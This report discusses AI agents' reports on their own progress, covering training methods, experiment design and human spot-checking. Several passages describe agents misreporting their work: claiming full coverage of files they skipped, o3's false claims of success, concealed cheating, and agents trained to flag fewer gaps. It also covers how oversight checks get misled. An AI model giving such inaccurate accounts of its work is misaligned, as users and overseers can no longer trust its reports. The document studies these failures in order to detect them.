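Even with two good rewards, training can mix them up. RePro gives the same credit to everything the agent writes in a turn, including its reasoning, percentage and action. An accurate percentage can therefore reinforce a bad action in the same turn, and a good action can reinforce an inaccurate percentage. It would be cleaner to apply the reward for the report only to the report's text.

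In OpenAI's confession training, which its researchers described in late 2025, the model gives its ordinary answer and then writes a second account of where it did and didn't follow its instructions. Training rewards this account only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the answer. An agent that had skipped 69 files could admit it there without lowering its reward, even if a grader would have marked down the same admission in its main report.

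This removes the penalty for honesty, but the grader still has to recognise a false confession. If it has no record of which files the agent opened, a confession that leaves out the skipped files may score as well as an honest one. The main report may also stay misleading, so the user has to see the confession too. That could work if the harness requests a confession after every run, since the models in Ghosh's tests disclosed their cheating when asked.

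### Rewarding an agent for admitting failure

Developers can also make false reports easy to recognise by setting impossible tasks. If a required file doesn't exist or a tool is broken, any claim to have finished is false, so the grader doesn't have to inspect the work. OpenAI trained models on such tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI had blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

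Training only on impossible tasks would bring back the do-nothing problem, because an agent could earn full marks by always giving up. Training also needs similar tasks that the agent can complete, where it earns more for finishing than for claiming that it can't. Even then, the agent might learn to report obstacles, such as a missing file, without learning to report omissions, such as the other 69 files it could have opened but didn't. Omissions are more awkward to admit, and tasks with missing files give the agent no practice in admitting them.

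The file reviews in OverclaimBench could all be completed, and they tested this second kind of admission. The GPT-5.6 models left 219 reviews incomplete and admitted it in only 14 of them, so 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

That rate doesn't show that the training had no effect, because there is no rate for untrained versions of the same models to compare it with. If untrained versions would have misled users in 99% of incomplete reviews, the training helped a little, and if they would have done so in 85%, it made things worse. The training could also have produced a large improvement on impossible tasks that didn't carry over to long, tedious ones. Smyth and colleagues cite a similar gap in work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, where standard safety training removed bad behaviour from tests that resembled chats but not from tests of agents.

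The models also differed in how their reports misled. The three GPT-5.6 models falsely claimed full coverage in 48% of their incomplete reviews, compared with 55% for the other nine models combined, but they failed to disclose the gap in 45%, compared with 21% for the others. Training that discouraged false statements without encouraging disclosure might produce this pattern, but the models differ in many other ways, as did the software that ran most of them. A reward that penalised only false statements would let an agent say nothing about the files it skipped. Requiring the agent to give a probability for every file would prevent that omission.

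## Designing an experiment that would show the skill has been learned

An agent has learned to judge its progress if its reports are accurate on kinds of work it never trained on, and nothing simpler than knowledge of the work explains that accuracy. The experiment proposed below would test this on the missing parts of long jobs, and nobody appears to have run one like it.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes closest to this kind of experiment. Hathidara trained a small agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to state after every action how likely the run was to succeed, and rewarded it for both success and accurate estimates. A comparison agent got the same training without the reward for accuracy. On household tasks, the AUROC of the estimates over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the exact reward, while the comparison agent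 reached 0.71.

The estimates improved after training because the agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. They were no better than before at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, although only 7 to 13 tasks allowed that comparison. The agent also predicted eventual success without identifying which parts of the task were already finished.

### Tasks with known parts

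Each task needs a list of parts, fixed in advance, and an acceptance check for each part, hidden from the agent. In *Interlock*, Hao, He and colleagues (2026) generate training tasks as graphs of linked requirements. Training on runs that a judge found to meet every mandatory requirement raised scores on three outside benchmarks by about 3 to 7 points, so generated tasks can teach skills that carry over to other work. An experiment on reporting would also have to keep the unfinished runs, or the agent would have no gaps to practise reporting. It should include finished runs as well, so that an agent can't do well by always reporting a gap.

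The test should use kinds of task that the agent didn't see in training. Two kinds of task differ if they have different sorts of parts and different evidence that a part is finished. If training covers software repairs and shop orders, the test could use file reviews, spreadsheets and research questions. New software repairs would be a weaker test, because the agent might have learned only that repairs usually lack documentation.

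*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) could supply some of the test tasks. It has 77 long command-line tasks in 13 domains and gives credit for partial work. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 37 of them, and only 192 of 1,145 runs passed, so agents would have plenty of unfinished work to report. Runs on the original *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) took 89 minutes and cost $10.80 on average. At that price, three attempts at all 77 tasks would cost about $2,500 per agent.

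The record of a run must also not reveal the gaps. If the last line of a log is "3 of 10 checks failed", an agent can copy the answer without judging anything. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) warns that when the record reveals the outcome, a benchmark measures who can read an obvious answer, and it leaves out two common sets of agent tasks for this reason.

### Four systems to compare

All four systems should use the same base model:

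- an untrained agent
- a work-only agent, trained to do the tasks
- a reporting agent, with the same training plus a squared-error reward for the probability it gives each part
- a separate estimator, which reads the request and the record but did none of the work

The work-only agent should also practise writing the list of probabilities, with a reward for the format but not for accuracy. Otherwise the reporting agent might score better only because it formats the list correctly.

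The separate estimator may be hard to beat even without training. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven off-the-shelf models two partial records of the same task, sometimes from different runs. The models correctly picked the record that was further along 92.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell to 74.7% when they had to place a record on a list of milestones, which is closer to the task in this experiment.

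The estimator should work from the task's list of parts rather than the agent's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a detector that checks each claim in a report against the record. It scored 93% on a measure that weighs faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points more than the same model given a one-line request. But this kind of detector can't catch a skipped part that the report doesn't mention, because there is no claim to check.

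### Two reporters and 200 missing parts

Suppose there are 100 tasks of ten parts each, and every task has two parts missing. Reporter A always says that 80% of the work is finished and names no missing parts. Reporter B always says 70% and names three parts per task that may be missing. Of the 300 parts it names, 150 are missing.

Two measures describe how well a reporter finds the gaps. Recall is the share of missing parts that it names, and precision is the share of named parts that are missing:

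*recall = 150 / 200 = 75%*

*precision = 150 / 300 = 50%*

| | Reporter A | Reporter B | Three random suspects per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the percentage | 0 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Missing parts named | 0 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Recall | 0% | 75% | 30% |
| Precision | None to score | 50% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

A is perfect if judged only by its percentage. But a checker who used A and had time to open 300 parts would have to choose them at random, and would find about 60 missing ones. Using B, she would find 150, and she would have to open about 750 parts at random to find that many.

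Testers can also easily correct B's percentage, but they can't turn A's answer into a list of suspects. Half of B's suspects are finished, and so are 650 of the 700 parts it doesn't name, or about 93%. If testers use those two rates as each part's chance of being finished, B's implied total is exactly 80%, the same as A's. Its average squared error per part is 0.12, compared with 0.16 for giving every part an 80% chance.

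Neither recall nor precision is enough alone. A system that lists all ten parts as missing every time has 100% recall, but only 20% precision when two are missing. The simplest remedy is to have every system rank the parts from most to least likely to be missing, and to compare recall over the same number of top-ranked parts. The number of missing parts should also vary from task to task. Otherwise, an agent could learn to report 80% progress without looking at the work.

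### Separating better reports from more finished work

Training can change how well an agent does its tasks as well as how it reports its progress. In TextWorld, a second set of tasks, Hathidara's agent succeeded in 15% of its runs before training and 26% after, so it was then judging a different mix of successes and failures.

An agent that gets better at its work can appear to get worse at reporting which parts are unfinished. If it leaves three parts in ten unfinished and names parts at random, its precision (the share of named parts that really are unfinished) will be 30% on average. Once it learns to leave only one in ten unfinished, the same guessing will give 10%.

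Testers can avoid the problem by having all four systems report on the same fixed histories, as Wang and colleagues did in StageIF. The testers would take equal numbers of runs from the three agents, cut each run after a set number of turns and, before any system replies, establish which parts are finished. Every system then reports on the same work, so any difference in scores must come from the reports.

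Each agent should also do some tasks itself and report on them, because reporting on its own work may differ from reporting on a fixed history. For these runs, testers would publish the share of parts finished separately from the accuracy of the reports. An agent that finds gaps in fixed histories but leaves similar gaps out of its own reports probably can find them but isn't using that ability.

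The experiment should also report scores from the middle of a run separately from scores at the end. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that the confidence agents stated at their last step distinguished failed runs from successful ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but uncertainty early in a run did not predict failure. Early reports on missing parts may be more reliable, because they concern only work already done.

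### Cues that could pass for knowledge

A model can seem to track progress when it is only counting frames. *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues, 2023) tested five models that estimate how much of an activity in a video is complete. On real videos of sports, cooking and surgery, the models mostly failed to beat a baseline that ignored the images and gave the average progress at each frame number. On the cooking videos, they did at least as well with random noise as with the real frames.

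Hathidara found a similar problem with agents. On recorded runs from three sets of tasks, a baseline that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. The trained agent's estimates scored 0.68 to 0.85, and fell below the baseline on two of the three sets. But they also contained information that the baseline lacked. After Hathidara removed whatever the baseline could predict, the trained estimates still scored 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained ones fell to about 0.5.

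The proposed experiment needs a baseline of the same kind, which sees the number of steps and the list of parts but nothing of the work. A second baseline should name whichever parts agents most often left out in training, such as the last ones on the list. Other cues need changes to the histories themselves:

| Misleading cue | Control | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | Two equally long runs of the same task, with different parts missing | Name the right part in each |
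| Context used | The same history, padded with irrelevant tool output | Keep the same answer |
| Typical length of a task | The same history, with a requirement added to the request or dropped from it | Change the answer for that requirement only |
| Confident wording | The agent's messages deleted, or rewritten to sound more or less sure | Keep the same answer |
| A record of having done the part | A part removed after the agent finished it | Name the removed part |

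The paired runs are the most important of these controls. A step counter gives the same answer for both runs, so it can be right about at most one of them. Knowing which tasks are hard doesn't help either, because both runs attempt the same task. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts across different software repairs, three simple measures of length predicted failure better than the model's activations did, but the length measures scored 0.50 between attempts at the same repair.

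Zhang and colleagues changed requests and recordings in a similar way to test ProgressCompass on 15 robot videos. When they cut videos short, one progress model's estimates were off by 50 points on average, another's by 33 and ProgressCompass's by 7. When they deleted steps from the requests, so that the robot had done more than it was asked, ProgressCompass was off by 16 points and the others by 24 to 40.

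They also paired videos with unrelated instructions, for which the correct progress is zero throughout. The model VLAC got this exactly right, but only because it scored low in general. Even with the correct instruction, it ended at −64. A control where the correct answer is always the same therefore needs to be paired with a test where the correct answer is different.

Removing a finished part is a fair test only if the agent can discover that it is missing. If a script deletes a finished chapter from a document, a later file listing should show that it is gone, or the agent should be able to look before it answers. Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model given the relevant files reported each defect they had planted, and stopped reporting it once they had removed it. Testers could similarly restore each missing part and check that the agent no longer reports it missing.

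Including a few tasks in which the record clearly shows which parts remain would also help. On artificial videos of a progress bar filling up, every model that de Boer and colleagues tested beat the frame counter, so the models' failures on real videos didn't mean they couldn't use visible progress. An agent that fails the clear tasks has probably misunderstood the question, and its other scores would be weak evidence about its judgement.

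### Results for and against learning

Before training anything, researchers should choose the comparison that will decide whether the agent has learned the skill. Hathidara chose in advance to compare attempts at the same task, and no version of the agent met the criterion. Without that choice, the better overall scores could have been mistaken for success.

A sensible choice here would be recall over three suspects per task, on fixed histories from new kinds of work. The result would be evidence of learning if the reporting agent clearly beat the work-only agent and both baselines, and kept its lead in the paired runs. Its answers should also follow the changes in the table, and it should finish about as much work as the work-only agent.

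Some improvements would not show that the agent had learned the skill. If only its calibration improved, it might just have learned how often it fails. That explains much of the fall in Hathidara's calibration error, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, because the agent's average confidence dropped towards its low success rate. If recall improved only on familiar kinds of task, the agent may have memorised which parts usually go missing. If the agent's lead disappeared when testers rewrote its messages, that would mean the agent had been judging by the wording.

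The work-only agent might also improve as much as the reporting agent. That would suggest that agents learn to see their gaps by learning to do the work, and that the extra reward adds nothing. If the separate estimator matched the reporting agent, the skill would still be real, but anything able to read the record could provide it. The choice between the two would then depend on cost.

### How many kinds of task are enough

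The strength of the evidence depends on how many independent kinds of task the reporting agent does better on, rather than the total number of tasks. If it does better on a thousand file reviews, it may have learned something about file reviews and nothing about progress in general.

If training had no effect, each kind would be equally likely to favour the reporting agent or the work-only agent. The chance that all *n* kinds would favour the same one is:

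*2 × (1/2)^n*

For five kinds this is 6.3%, which misses the usual 5% threshold, and for six it is 3.1%. Six is therefore the bare minimum, and it requires a clean sweep. With more kinds, the result can survive some exceptions:

| Kinds tested | Kinds that must favour the reporting agent | Chance of this if training helps on 80% of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 26% |
| 12 | 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 15 | 80% |

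Twelve kinds of task would be reasonable for a first experiment, but it could easily miss a real effect, and twenty would be much safer. A test that also uses the size of each difference, like the one Wang and colleagues applied to their 12 scenarios, may detect an effect more easily when there are exceptions, but it still needs at least six kinds. Running each task more times makes the score for its kind more precise but doesn't increase the number of kinds.

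The 13 domains in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* probably amount to fewer than 13 independent tests, because an agent works through a command line in all of them and might learn signs of completion that appear only there. A better experiment would use some of those domains and add work done in other ways, such as customer service or editing documents. Training results also vary by chance, so the experiment should run each agent's training at least three times. If every agent uses the same base model, the experiment can show only that this model can learn the skill, however many kinds of task it includes.

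## Directing human checks to the parts most likely to be missing

Suppose an agent passes such a test and can give a useful probability for each part of a job. The person responsible for the job rarely has time to check everything, so she must choose which parts to open. She can rank them by how much loss each hour of checking should prevent:

*priority = p × d × L / c*

Here *p* is the chance that the part is missing, *d* is the chance that a check finds the gap if there is one, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it now, and *c* is the effort the check takes. If a gap would take 2 hours to fill today but 10 hours once a customer discovered it, *L* is 8 hours. When *L* and *c* are both in hours, a priority below 1 means the check takes more time than it is expected to save.

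### An example with eight parts

A job has eight parts, whose chances of being missing are 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 50%. Every gap would do the same damage. Checking a part takes an hour and always finds a gap if there is one, and the reviewer has four hours. On average, 1.34 parts are missing.

| How she chooses four parts | Gaps found, on average | Share of all gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chances, all correct | 1.20 | 90% |
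| At random | 0.67 | 50% |
| Highest stated chances, when the agent wrongly rates the 50% part at 2% | 0.75 | 56% |

One bad estimate removes most of the advantage, and the reviewer can't tell this from the estimates. By the agent's figures, only 0.86 parts are missing on average, so she would expect her four checks to find 87% of the gaps. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) studies how a searcher's expected chance of finding something differs from the true chance. It proves that the searcher's figure is right if she treats every place as equally likely and equally easy to search, but then she has no estimates to guide her.

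Advani measured how much ranking helps by ordering the τ²-bench runs by a text classifier's scores instead of the agent's estimates. Reviewers would find 51% of the false successes by checking the 5% of runs with the highest scores, 72% by checking 10%, and 89% by checking 20%. They would find fewer with each extra hour, because the share of checked runs that were false successes falls from 72% to 50% and then to 31%.

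The ranking changes when some gaps matter more than others. If a part has a 5% chance of being missing and its omission would lose 50 hours, the expected loss is 2.5 hours. That is more than the 2-hour expected loss from a part with a 50% chance of being missing whose omission would lose 4 hours. If both take equally long to check, the reviewer should check the 5% part first.

Unequal losses also make calibration more important. If the agent had put the 5% part at 3%, that part's expected loss would have been 1.5 hours and it would have dropped to second place. The agent would still have ranked the two parts correctly by their chance of being missing, so the mistake would not have changed its AUROC. The person who assigned the job should estimate the losses, since she knows what she would lose from an omission.

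Ranking checks by time saved per hour can also give the wrong order when some checks are long. Suppose the reviewer has four hours and must choose between a one-hour check that should save 2 hours and a four-hour check that should save 6. The short check saves more per hour, but if she does it first, she no longer has time for the long one, which should save more in total.

### When a check can miss the gap

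A reviewer can open an unfinished part and not notice what is wrong. In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out how to divide a search among several places when searchers may look in the right place and still miss what they are looking for. Search teams have since used related methods to look for the submarine USS Scorpion and the flight recorders of Air France Flight 447.

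Suppose each check in the example finds a gap only 70% of the time. If the reviewer checks the 50% part and finds nothing, its chance of being missing falls to 23%:

*0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.23*

That is still more than 20%, so she should check it again before she opens the 20% part. If she updates the ranking after every check, she finds an average of 0.91 gaps in four checks, compared with 0.84 if she checks each of the top four parts once.

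This assumes that a second look is independent of the first. A reviewer who has misunderstood a requirement will probably misunderstand it again, so it is better to use a different person or a different kind of check for the second look. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, but all the reviewers together caught 93.

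Repeating the same kind of check can be useless. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), researchers planted one defect in each of 24 evidence files about work on computer networks. Two AI verifiers assessed every file three times and accepted all 24, while a simple rule-based program rejected all 24. The program had an advantage because the researchers wrote it to catch those kinds of defect. A reviewer who knows what a gap looks like should therefore use a rule-based test where possible.

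The reviewer can also decide how long to spend on each part. In Koopman's basic model, a search of *V* minutes finds a gap with probability *1 − e^(−V/κ)*, where *κ* is the average time needed to find a gap that is there. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies this model to checking AI drafts that contain at most one serious defect. If one treats each part of a job as a separate draft, the best time to spend on it is:

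*V = κ ln(pL/κ)*

If *pL* is less than *κ*, the part isn't worth checking. With a *κ* of 5 minutes and an *L* of 590 minutes, the reviewer should spend about 20 minutes on a part with a 50% chance of being missing, 12 minutes at 10% and 4 minutes at 2%. She should skip anything below 0.85%. The part at 50% is 25 times as likely to be missing as the part at 2%, but it should get only about five times as much time. If she doesn't have that much time, she should cut the same number of minutes from every check and skip any part that has none left.

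She may not need to know in advance how much time she has. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) gives conditions under which a single plan is best no matter when the search ends. Extra time spent searching a place must always help, but by less and less. A long test that reveals nothing until it finishes doesn't meet this condition.

In Lijo's model, if a reviewer spends the best length of time checking, the share of drafts that go out with a defect stays the same however often the agent makes mistakes, until the agent is good enough that she shouldn't check at all. Until then, a better agent only saves her time.

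In this model, an agent that overstates its progress does more harm than one that understates it by the same factor. If the reviewer believes that defects are ten times rarer than they are, she saves about 12 minutes of work per draft, but she is 33.5 minutes worse off overall because of the defects she misses. If she believes that defects are ten times more common than they are, she loses only 7 minutes.

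### Experiments with human reviewers

The following experiments all tested marks and summaries other than an agent's estimates of which parts were missing, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would use such estimates.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, came closest. They asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge an agent's answers to research questions, half of which were wrong. Each participant judged four answers using the standard record of the agent's steps and four using a new display. The display listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, with links to the evidence.

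The researchers made the marks by hand, following the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick.

| | Standard record | Requirements marked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

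With the new display, participants made two more correct judgements out of 48, because they rejected two fewer right answers. The study's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With the new one, they caught errors faster but were also more confident when they missed them.

The sample was small. Participants could also use a browser, so many of them redid the task, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. One participant complained that a tick made the system look 100% confident. A probability for each requirement would avoid that, but the study didn't test one.

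In an earlier experiment by the same team, participants caught 65% of errors when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, and 39% when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps. The questions differed between the displays, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A progress display that shows only completed steps could mislead people in the same way.

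Lijo tested more directly whether a confident status reduces checking, though with AI agents as reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. In this part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let none of these drafts through. When he told it the rate was only 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

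The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the harm came entirely from not looking. A warning didn't solve the problem, because in 26 of the 40 reviews that included one, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. However, the prompt penalized both lookups and errors, so the reviewer was mostly following the trade-off it had been given, and people may respond differently.

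Marking parts of an AI's work seems to help people if the marks predict what needs attention. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers worked with code suggested by an AI model. Highlighting the words and symbols that people were most likely to edit helped them work faster and make more targeted edits. Highlighting those that the model had been least likely to generate was no better than highlighting nothing. A model's uncertainty about its wording is evidently a poor guide to where its mistakes are.

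Marking some parts for checking can also draw people's attention away from the rest. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) recorded 29 professional developers as they reviewed programs with or without an automatic review to start from. Those who had one concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

The results were better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns rulings against defendants who fail to respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked whether each case met a list of legal requirements, and some had an assistant that cited evidence for its assessments. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster, depending on the requirement.

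The citations may have helped by making each check easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes five experiments in which people engaged more with AI output when checking it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. A display of missing parts should therefore link each part to its evidence and show the consequences of leaving it out.

Reviewers may do better if they don't see the agent's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers. A reviewer could likewise answer "Does this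 file contain the fix?" before seeing whether the agent claims it does.

Managers may overestimate *d*. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often disagreed with a wrong rating without changing their own.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling images missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare. In one experiment, they missed more than half when only 10% of the images contained a target. Directing checks to the parts most likely to be missing may reduce this problem, because the reviewer would come across missing parts more often. In the eight-part example, the four parts most likely to be missing have an average chance of 30%, compared with 3.5% for the other four. A reviewer would probably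 be least alert when checking parts that look finished. Managers could mix in a few parts they know are missing, which might keep her alert and would show how often she notices them.

### Why some checks should be random

If reviewers check only the parts that an agent flags, they won't learn what it failed to flag. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports from interviews with 17 developers that people already oversee agents mostly by spot-checking and judgement instead of reviewing everything. But a developer who checks whatever looks suspicious isn't choosing at random, and she may overlook the same problems as the agent.

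In the eight-part example, the reviewer could choose three parts by their stated chances and the fourth at random from the rest. The average number of gaps found would then be:

| Choice of four checks | Estimates correct | 50% part wrongly rated at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Four directed | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Three directed, one random | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| Four random | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The random check wastes little effort if the agent is right and helps if it is wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) found a similar benefit in a simulation of error reviews in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. The simulation varied the share of detectable errors that an AI system flagged. When that share fell from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that met the error target fell from 21 to 17 if people reviewed only flagged cases, but only from 27 to 25 if they also carried out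 ordinary reviews.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for combining directed and random checks. Reviewers check every item with a confidence score below a threshold, along with a random share of the items above it. The procedure then adjusts the threshold based on what they find, to keep the share of errors that nobody checks close to a target set by the user.

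Suppose the target is 10%, reviewers spot-check 5% of the items above the threshold, and the procedure's step size is 0.01. Each error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.001. Each error found in a spot check raises it by 0.17, because with only 5% of items checked, that error represents about 20 errors above the threshold. Without spot checks, the threshold could only fall, and reviewers would check less and less no matter how many errors were above it.

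The procedure doesn't need calibrated scores, although better scores reduce the amount of checking. In tests on screening unsafe AI responses, annotating interviews and labelling data, the share of errors left unchecked mostly stayed near the target. But with the settings above, guaranteeing a result within 5 percentage points of the target takes data containing about 2,400 errors, so the procedure suits a company that reviews thousands of runs better than a person who reviews one job. The procedure also assumes that reviewers never miss an error and that every check takes the same effort.

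Random checks also allow a reviewer to say how much could still be missing. If *k* randomly chosen parts that the agent reported as finished all prove to be finished, the 95% upper bound on the missing share is:

*1 − 0.05^(1/k)*

After 20 clean checks, the bound is still about 14%. It takes 59 clean checks to get it below 5%, and 352 to get it below 0.85%, the level at which Lijo's reviewer could stop checking. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean checks.

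These figures apply when the parts come from a very large collection. In a small job, the checked parts are a larger share of the whole, so the bound is somewhat tighter. If an agent reports 80 files finished, and a person checks 20 of them at random and finds all 20 finished, the upper bound is nine missing files, or 11% of the 80.

Imperfect checks weaken the conclusion much more. If reviewers notice only 44% of gaps, as in *EduPanel*, 20 clean checks leave an upper bound of about 32%, and getting it below 5% takes 135 clean checks. The sample also has to be random, because 20 clean checks of the easiest files are no evidence that the difficult ones are complete.

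### How directed checking goes wrong

Directed checks can't find a missing part that isn't on the list. An agent that overlooks a requirement won't estimate a probability for it, and random checks drawn from the same list will miss it too. Omissions are also hard to notice in the work itself. The seven errors that none of Litvak's AI reviewers caught were all omissions, which he made by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake.

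A part missing from the agent's list may go unnoticed until, for example, a customer complains about it. To find missing parts earlier, a person can write her own list from the original request without seeing the agent's. Suppose the agent lists 20 parts and she lists 18, of which 15 are the same. Together, the lists contain 23 different parts. If the two lists are independent, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24, so there is probably about one more part that neither of them listed. If she and the agent tend to overlook the same parts, the true number is higher.

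An agent can also avoid missing any gaps by flagging every part. Checking flagged parts then finds no more gaps than checking parts at random, and people may start to ignore the flags. Programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* disliked designs that highlighted too much. Asking the agent to rank all the parts prevents it from flagging everything, as does a reward based on the squared error of its estimates.

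The opposite problem arises if developers reward agents for raising few flags. An agent can lower the number just by reporting fewer gaps, and a manager might mistake the drop for better work. Random checks of unflagged parts would reveal this. If flags fall from ten per job to two while the share of unflagged parts with gaps rises from 2% to 6%, the agent has become less open about its gaps.

A similar problem can arise even without a reward for few flags. If developers train the agent on the results of human checks, but reviewers open only flagged parts, the agent isn't penalized for an unflagged gap because nobody finds it. Training should therefore include the random checks of unflagged parts, with each result weighted to also represent the parts nobody opened. If reviewers open one unflagged part in 20, each result should count 20 times.

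Estimates can also become less reliable after a model update. Advani's classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks from the same benchmark. When he trained them on 2024 models' runs on the benchmark's predecessor and tested them on the newer runs, the AUROC was 0.73. An agent's own estimates could lose accuracy in the same way, or become more accurate but less well calibrated because the new model finishes more of its work.

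Random checks show drift as a change in the share of parts that are missing, but small samples are hard to interpret. If that share rises from 2% to 10% after an update, a sample of 20 parts has an 88% chance of including at least one missing part. The chance was already 33% before the update, so finding a single missing part is weak evidence of change. Finding two or more is much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is 61% after the update and only 6% before it.

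*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends choosing some audits at random for this reason, so organisations can follow trends. It calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of detecting at least one failure if a quarter of cases fail. That is enough to notice a severe problem but not a small one. After a model update, reviewers should restart their count of clean checks, because the earlier checks were done on a different agent.

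People who use a ranking to decide what to check should also be careful about replacing it. *PairAudit* (2026) spends part of the review budget on checking whether a new ranking is an improvement before adopting it. In one test, this led to 1,097 corrected errors, compared with 863 when the same change was made without an audit. The total budget, including the audit, was the same in both cases.

### Stopping, continuing or handing the task over

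The same estimates can help decide what the agent should do next, but each decision depends on something different.

| Decision | What the estimate has to get right | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts to check | Which parts are most likely to be missing | Time spent on finished parts |
| Whether to stop | Whether anything is missing | Unfinished work accepted |
| Where to continue | Which parts the agent should return to | Wasted computation, or damage to finished work |
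| Whether to hand over | Whether the agent can finish the rest | A person's time, or an agent that stays stuck |

Deciding when to stop is the most demanding use of the estimates, because one missing part can make the whole job a failure. If the gaps in the eight-part example are independent of each other, the chance that nothing is missing is only 19%, even though 83% of the parts are finished on average. With 80 independent parts that each have a 98% chance of being finished, the chance that all of them are finished is about 20%. Small errors in the estimates also add up. If each part had a 99% chance instead, the chance that all 80 are finished would be about 45%. A harness that relies on the agent's reports to decide when to stop should therefore treat high probabilities as a reason to run acceptance checks, not to skip them.

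Sending the agent back to a suspicious part may cost a few cents of computation, so it can be worthwhile even at a 5% chance of a gap, which would be too low to justify a person's time. The harness could use the same ranking rule with the agent's costs instead of the reviewer's, and leave a person to check what remains. Each part the agent revisits would need a new acceptance check or a new estimate, because the agent's claim to have filled the gap is no better evidence than its original report. The harness should also rerun the checks on finished parts, in case the agent has broken something.

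Whether an agent should hand a task to a person depends less on how much is finished than on whether the agent can do the rest. An agent that lacks a password, for example, should ask for help even if almost everything else is done. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that agents doing research should pause for human review when their confidence falls below a threshold or when they have used a set amount of computing time. The time limit would catch an agent that is stuck but still confident.

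Two agents that do almost equally good work on their own can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. Measuring task success alone would not have shown this difference.
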